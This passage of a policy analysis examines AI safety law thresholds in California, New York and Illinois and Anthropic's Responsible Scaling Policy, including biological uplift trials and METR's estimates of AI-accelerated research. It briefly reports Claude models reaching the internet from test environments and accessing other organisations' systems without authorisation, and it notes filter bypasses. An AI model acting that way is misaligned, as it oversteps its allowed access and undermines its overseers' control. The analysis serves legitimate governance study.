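These audits should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. They will not help much in checking who has crossed the threshold, because only companies that already count as large frontier developers must hire an auditor. A company that wrongly estimates its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, and has no other model above the threshold, does not have to hire an auditor who could correct the estimate.

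| Text | Compute trigger | Additional test | Who can change the compute number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or over 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
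| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million, or over $5 million for distilled models | Legislature | Amended in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Legislature | In force from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Legislature | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

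### From the model to the company

Biden's order based its requirements only on the model. The three state laws apply one test to the model and then another to the company that made it, and some scholars would drop the model test altogether.

Revenue is a practical threshold because companies already calculate it and it identifies those that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has sold anything. By Clark's estimate the run costs $210 million to $300 million, so the start-up would have been a large developer under the original RAISE Act. Under the amended act it must provide a short transparency report and notice of any incidents, but it needs no safety framework and faces none of the fines for failing to publish or report. A supermarket chain with $600 million in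 sales would have all the duties if it trained the same model.

The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows very fast can release its most capable model months before the heavier duties begin. The three statutes do not adjust the $500 million for inflation, so they will slowly come to cover companies that are smaller in real terms.

The compute threshold still matters for companies above the revenue threshold, because their duties mostly concern their frontier models. A large developer need not publish a transparency report for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if that model outperforms the company's older models above the compute threshold. GPT-5's training compute was close enough to the threshold that an outsider could not say with confidence whether it was above or below.

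California followed the experts' advice against using compute alone, but only in form, because legislators added a measure of developers' revenue instead of the measures of risk and use that the experts had suggested.

### Who may revise the definitions

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change the 10^26 FLOP threshold itself, although legislators had been willing to give a state agency that power a year earlier under SB 1047.

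SB 53 gives the department clearer instructions than the European Commission has. The definition of a frontier model should apply to "foundation models at the frontier", and the definition of a large developer should apply to well-resourced companies. As long as the largest training runs keep growing, these instructions favour a higher threshold. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour compute over measures of capability. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

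New York's office will include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois Senate's text has the state's emergency management agency do the same from 2029. New York's office may also make rules to implement the act and may add reporting requirements. The section that grants this power does not mention the definitions, so the office probably could not replace a number written in the statute.

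This arrangement prevents a regulator from quietly weakening the threshold. But it is slow, and three legislatures would have to act to keep the laws aligned. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and New York did not, a company whose model was trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds would gain little, since it would still have to comply in New York. Ziosi counts which companies the rules should cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. However, the officials who implement SB 53 can only advise on the definitions.

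### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord avoids the problem of a fixed line going out of date by naming its members. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an external auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The signatories will also meet regularly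 to agree on standards. They had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

With a list of names, nobody has to count operations, and a signatory cannot escape its commitments by training a more efficient model. The list works as long as it covers the companies at the frontier, but a seventh company that got there would have no commitments until it chose to sign. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and its text leaves open whether the measures should ever become law. Writing a list of names into a statute would be much harder, because legislators would have to justify including each company and amend the law whenever the industry changed.

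### Harm without meaningful human oversight

Compute and revenue determine which companies the state laws cover, and the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what those companies must guard against. The definition is almost identical in all three states. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

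The oversight clause is a contribution threshold, since it depends on how much of the act the AI carried out on its own. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to attack a payment network and causes $1.2 billion in damage. If a gang member reads each suggestion, chooses the targets and runs every command, the clause does not apply, because a person has supervised the attack throughout. If the gang instead gives an agent a single instruction and returns the next day to find the attack finished, the clause applies, even though the victims and the damage are the same. As people leave agents to work alone more often, the clause covers more attacks without any change in its wording.

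Cases in between will be difficult. If the gang member approves 300 steps without reading them, a court would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight. The clause also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Read literally, it excludes a billion-dollar attack that the attacker closely supervised, even if the model supplied all the skill. Legislators may have wanted to leave human criminals to the criminal law, but a safety framework that follows this wording closely could neglect some of the most damaging uses of a model.

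Models already act without supervision in ways the drafters had in mind. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. None is known to have caused damage near $1 billion. The oversight clause would have excluded most cyber incidents when agents rarely acted alone, but increasingly it is the $1 billion threshold that excludes them.

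### Help that is already public

All three states exclude the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get that information in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois law keeps this exclusion. The baseline for the exclusion therefore changes as people publish new information.

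Suppose a model explains how to get past a difficult step in making a toxic agent, and no public source explains it. The risk from that answer can count towards catastrophic risk. If a chemist publishes the method in a journal two years later, the exclusion applies, even though the model's answer is the same. The exclusion is reasonable in that the answer now adds less to what a determined person could find, but the answer may still help someone who would never have found or understood the article.

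Legislators required a source "other than a foundation model", which prevented developers from citing each other's chatbots as the baseline. But people post chatbot answers online. If someone had copied the model's explanation onto a website before the chemist published, a developer could argue that the website was the public source, and the definition does not settle whether that argument would succeed. This gap will matter more as AI writes more of the web.

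The words "substantially similar form" also limit the exclusion. If a model combines many scattered papers into one working procedure, or tells a user why an attempt failed, its help may not exist anywhere in that form, even if every fact in it is public. The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, and an agent that orders the ingredients and operates the laboratory equipment does more than provide information, even if the recipe is public.

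## Anthropic's safety triggers and the biological weapons threshold

The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company decides which abilities its framework covers and how it will respond to them. Anthropic published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two years before California required one. The policy's thresholds are based on a model's abilities, so gains in training efficiency do not put them out of date. But Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could rewrite the policy whenever its board agreed.

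### The if-then form

Anthropic built the policy from what it calls if-then commitments. If a model reached a given ability, such as serious help with biological weapons, then a stricter set of safeguards had to be in place. Some safeguards limited misuse by customers, and others protected the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would be able to do.

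Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. A security team that ran late could therefore delay a launch, which gave everyone else at the company a reason to help it finish.

When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that a crossed threshold might persuade governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

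### Revisions before the first trigger

The original policy specified its tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer. A model that stayed within the test limits was supposed to need at least six times more effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency) before it acquired the dangerous ability. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and the buffer lasts about eight months. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, the buffer lasts about five and a half months.

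Anthropic dropped both the fixed tests and the buffer in October 2024, with version 2.0 of its policy. From then on, it had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, it made the change because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

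Those are good reasons, but Anthropic had also just failed to meet the requirement. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had also finished a round of testing three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

The same revision weakened the trigger for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. The first version required ASL-3 safeguards for a model with this ability. Version 2.0 made the ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now believed abilities at that level did not need ASL-3. The revision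 also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Then, on 14 May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old standard did not require the company to defend against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one did not require it to defend against any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. In *Time* that day, Perrigo (2025) called the launch the policy's "first real test".

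Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat depends on many people having unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it) than from theft. But a thief who put the weights online would give many people the same access. The argument therefore depends on how likely a skilled insider is to do that, and Anthropic judged that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if the company had reached this view a year before the standard applied to it.

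### The biological threshold

ASL-3 applied when a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.4 keeps the test for chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic concentrated on biology and tried to turn this standard into a number by measuring uplift as a ratio:

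uplift = score with the model ÷ score without it

Anthropic describes its main attempt in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report it published with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

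The control group scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points. Participants given Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and those given Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Under its threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8× was acceptable, and 5× or more was a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore just inside the acceptable range. Every participant in the trial still made critical errors.

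The result is less reassuring than it looks. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant a 2.8× uplift, and groups this small can easily differ by much more than 2.5 points. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because that would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan also leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

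Other tests of the same model pointed in different directions:

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant risk | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above it, as an earlier model already was |
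| Questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3. In a later post on biological risk, it explained that it had activated the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model was over the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI filters that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined whether tests like Anthropic's reveal much about an amateur's chances of making a weapon.

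Anthropic still had more evidence of this kind than other companies did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners could carry out the work, which written plans cannot show. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical guidance.

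The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42,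 with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but its results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

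Some results suggest why the models helped less than their test scores implied. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences or reagents, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who are better at using chatbots, or who have models connected to laboratory software, might do considerably better. But the trial also left out some of the difficulty of a real project, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

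The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together major AI developers. It had a seat on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on aspects of the design, but it had no authority over them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic found that its models had entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The models pass most of the biological tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Better evidence has to come from long trials, and developers release stronger models before those trials finish.

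Hong and colleagues' trial shows how this happens. It started on 26 June 2025 with Claude Opus 4 among the models. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out while participants were still working, and the researchers added both. By the time the results appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Slow trials can still be useful, but they are better at showing that a line of models has become dangerous than at showing that the newest one is still safe. If novices had made large gains with Opus 4, Anthropic could reasonably have assumed that they would do at least as well with Opus 4.6. The finding that they gained little from Opus 4 is much weaker evidence about a model two or three releases later.

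A company with an if-then rule has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic chose to act when it could no longer rule the ability out, which makes the effective threshold lower than the written one. This was practical for ASL-3 because, by Anthropic's own account, the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. But the uncertainty weakened its case for asking anyone else to act. A government is unlikely to impose costly rules on a whole industry because one company says it can't rule out a danger.

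### Baselines fixed in the past

Anthropic has fixed the baseline for one of its thresholds. In version 3.4, a model meets the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do something that would "otherwise" require recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons has no such footnote, although Anthropic also measured success against the tools of 2023 in the Opus 4 system card.

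OpenAI uses an earlier baseline. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so OpenAI's baseline includes no modern chatbot, while Anthropic's includes GPT-4. If GPT-4 helped novices at all, the same model would show more uplift under OpenAI's rule than under Anthropic's.

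A fixed baseline gets harder to recreate each year. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots, messaging services and the AI summaries in search results, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. In a few years it may be difficult to find novices who haven't learned from chatbots, or websites written without their help. Testers will then have to estimate what people could have done in 2023.

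For known weapons, Anthropic has more or less stopped relying on the comparison, since it now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections without waiting for a new measurement.

### What happens if rivals set the baseline

The alternative is to compare each model with what competitors already offer. In the plan-writing trial, people with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. If a rival had been selling a model as helpful as Sonnet 4, Anthropic could have reported an uplift of 1.5× instead of 2.53×, even though Opus 4's capabilities would have been the same.

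In a hypothetical case, novices using 2023 tools succeed at a dangerous project 2% of the time. Two companies take turns releasing models, and each release raises the success rate by half.

| Release | Success rate | Uplift over 2023 tools | Uplift over the rival's last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3% | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Company B | 4.5% | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| Company A | 6.8% | 3.4× | 1.5× |
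| Company B | 10.1% | 5.1× | 1.5× |

The third model passes Anthropic's 2.8× limit and the fourth passes 5× when measured against the fixed baseline. Against the moving baseline, no model comes close to either limit, and both companies can truthfully report that they added little, even though novices succeed five times as often as before. The least careful company would also set the moving baseline for everyone, because an unguarded model counts as help that people can already get.

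The rival baseline has some merit when a company is deciding about a single product. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, filters on a commercial chatbot will stop fewer people. The filters still do some good, since many people will use the product they already have, and not everyone can run a large model on their own computer.

### Clauses about competitors

All three companies' frameworks take account of what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier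 Safety Framework have a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It divided the policy into measures it plans to take whatever others do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It now says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The general commitment to pause is gone. In its place are promises that depend on what competitors are doing:

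| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
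| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crosses only a biological threshold triggers no delay under these clauses. The clauses also don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would not have committed to any delay in that case, though a later revision clarifies that it can still pause whenever it wants.

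Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks from its models, even if it contributes little to the total risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it.

### Whether the pause was ever a commitment

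Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, since total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic adds that some of the safeguards it once expected to need may be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

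A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used illustrative numbers to make the argument against stopping alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every competitor can choose similar numbers that favor itself. The argument also leaves out any effect that a pause might have on other companies or on governments, and Anthropic originally adopted the policy partly in the hope of influencing both.

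The opposing argument is that a commitment matters only when it is hard to keep. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and very few people would have been reassured by a promise to pause unless pausing would put it behind them. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic said that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". On this view, it removed the commitment because it expected that the commitment would require it to pause.

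Not all of the revisions came from learning something about the danger. The change to the autonomy trigger did, or at least Anthropic gave a reason based on what models at that level could do. But it dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could measure it. For version 3.0, it cited ambiguous tests, slow governments and safeguards that it could not achieve alone, none of which is a reason to think that the models had become less dangerous.

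In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly. It could have kept the pause in its written policy and defined ASL-4 so weakly that it would always comply, but it says it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. The earlier version also affected the company's behaviour, since Anthropic built and activated the ASL-3 filters when it could have cited the 2.53× result as a reason not to.

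An activated safeguard can still miss some conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, contractors' conversations had bypassed the biological filters for eleven months. The pause commitment would not have prevented this, because the safeguards were formally in place. The public learned of the bypass through the Risk Reports that version 3.0 introduced.

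### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

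Amodei presented the delay as a choice, saying that the company had acted "proactively" to hold itself to a higher standard. No security incident had prompted it, and the announcement does not name any threshold that required it. But parts of the policy were active by then, according to a *Financial Times* report of 19 November relayed in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

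Anthropic thus paused nine months after removing its commitment to do so. This is some evidence for its claim that it would still slow down when it saw good reason to. But the pause is hard for outsiders to assess, because without a stated trigger they cannot tell what would have made it longer or what has to be true before training starts. Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training in the meantime.

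Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the AI industry must slow down, but still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would apply to every company a rule close to the one Anthropic set itself in 2023. It would address the objection that a careful developer cannot stop alone, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, using the same quick tests and slow trials that left Anthropic unsure.

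## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the statement to an amended share-offering document. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that that model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

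To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how much of its research progress comes from AI, but it cannot observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. The delay clauses it adopted in February 2026 apply only to models that cross this threshold. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company worries about automated research more than most other threats. Very fast progress could give one country or group a decisive lead, and an AI with dangerous goals could turn the technology it was developing against people. Faster AI research would also bring forward every other risk from AI.

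### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic has changed the wording several times:

| Version of the policy | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "Fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, in AI or in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons |
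| 3.1, 2026 | Double the pace at which AI capabilities improve, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 text | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of progress for reasons plausibly due to automation |

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold at about the time its models were getting close to it. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that this ability was harder to rule out than it had been for earlier models. Anthropic had treated any score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks as ruling out entry-level ability, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

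A reasonable argument for the change is that the dangers Anthropic describes come mainly from rapid progress, and a company that automates its most junior researchers may not progress much faster. But Anthropic already knew this in 2024, and the new threshold was much further away.

### Doubling a rate that compounds

Anthropic measures progress by effective scale-up, or how many times more compute its previous model would have needed to match the new one. In the policy's example, the baseline is a 9× effective scale-up per year. Two years at that rate give 81× (9 × 9), so the pace of progress has doubled when 81× happens in a single year. An 18× scale-up in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

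Because the baseline is squared, a small error in it changes the threshold a lot. If baseline progress were really 12× a year, doubling the pace would take 144× in a year, and a year of 81× would be only 1.8 times the usual pace. Version 2 of the policy used the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic put at about 35× a year, so doubling the pace required a scale-up of roughly 1,000×.

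According to Zinner, Anthropic now compares the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. A doubling counts only if it is plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed.

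### When people slow down and AI speeds up

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how the test works if AI contributes more while people contribute less. Suppose researchers working alone used to produce a 9× scale-up per year. The easier ideas then run out, and the researchers would manage only 3× without AI. AI supplies another factor of 3, so the company still achieves 9×.

A counterfactual test compares the company's progress with what the same people would achieve without AI. They would need two years at 3× a year to reach 9×, so AI has doubled the pace. But the company's rate of progress is exactly the same as before, so it has not crossed the threshold under the July clarification.

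Anthropic can observe the trend, but it would have to guess how fast it would have progressed without AI. The trend also fits the worry about sudden shifts in power, since rivals and governments have as much time to react as before if the pace is steady. It fits the worry about control less well, because the company in the example would lose half its pace if it stopped using AI, which makes it harder to switch off a model it has come to distrust. The replacement test would eventually apply to a company that had handed over all its research while its pace stayed steady, but a company could hand over most of its research without meeting either test.

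Measures of the share of work done by AI give much larger figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they once had. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code without accounting for quality.

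Even AI that wrote perfect code would speed up research less than it sped up programming. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% remains, so the researcher works at most about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines productivity more strictly. By its definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

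### Surveys and saturated tests

In its February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

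The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or double the output. Yet Anthropic's best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year. One would expect this gap between individual productivity and overall progress if faster individual work translates only partly into faster progress.

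METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by 19%.

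Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from automating all of Anthropic's research. METR's most important objection to this reasoning was that AI could speed up research considerably before it automated everything. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report.

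By then, the conventional tests were little help because Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one of Anthropic's internal research suites. By August, Anthropic was acknowledging growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to rely more on the pace of progress.

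### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but believed AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. With a 9× baseline, that is a scale-up of 76× in a year, while an acceleration of 2 would require 81×.

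"Less than 2" was therefore literally true of Anthropic's estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right, since nobody can measure this quantity to within 3%. A threshold set at a round number encourages this sort of reporting, because 1.97 and 1.2 are both below 2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had a broader complaint about the August report. He argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic repeatedly conceded versions of the objections to its case without changing its conclusions.

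### Measuring the pace from inside the company

METR then examined the question in much greater depth. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI within the company. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

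Their main yardstick was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed its index to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It gives each model one number for ability and each test one for difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best fit the known scores:

expected score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope describes how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the best models gained 10 points of ability a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the pace would have risen by a factor of 1.9.

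METR's main estimate is a factor of 1.9, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column below converts each result into a yearly scale-up, using the policy's illustrative 9× baseline.

| Result | Pace relative to the earlier period | Equivalent yearly scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× | 65× |
| 95% interval | 1.5× to 2.8× | 27× to 470× |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× | 11× to 585× |
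| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | 22× |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2× | 81× |

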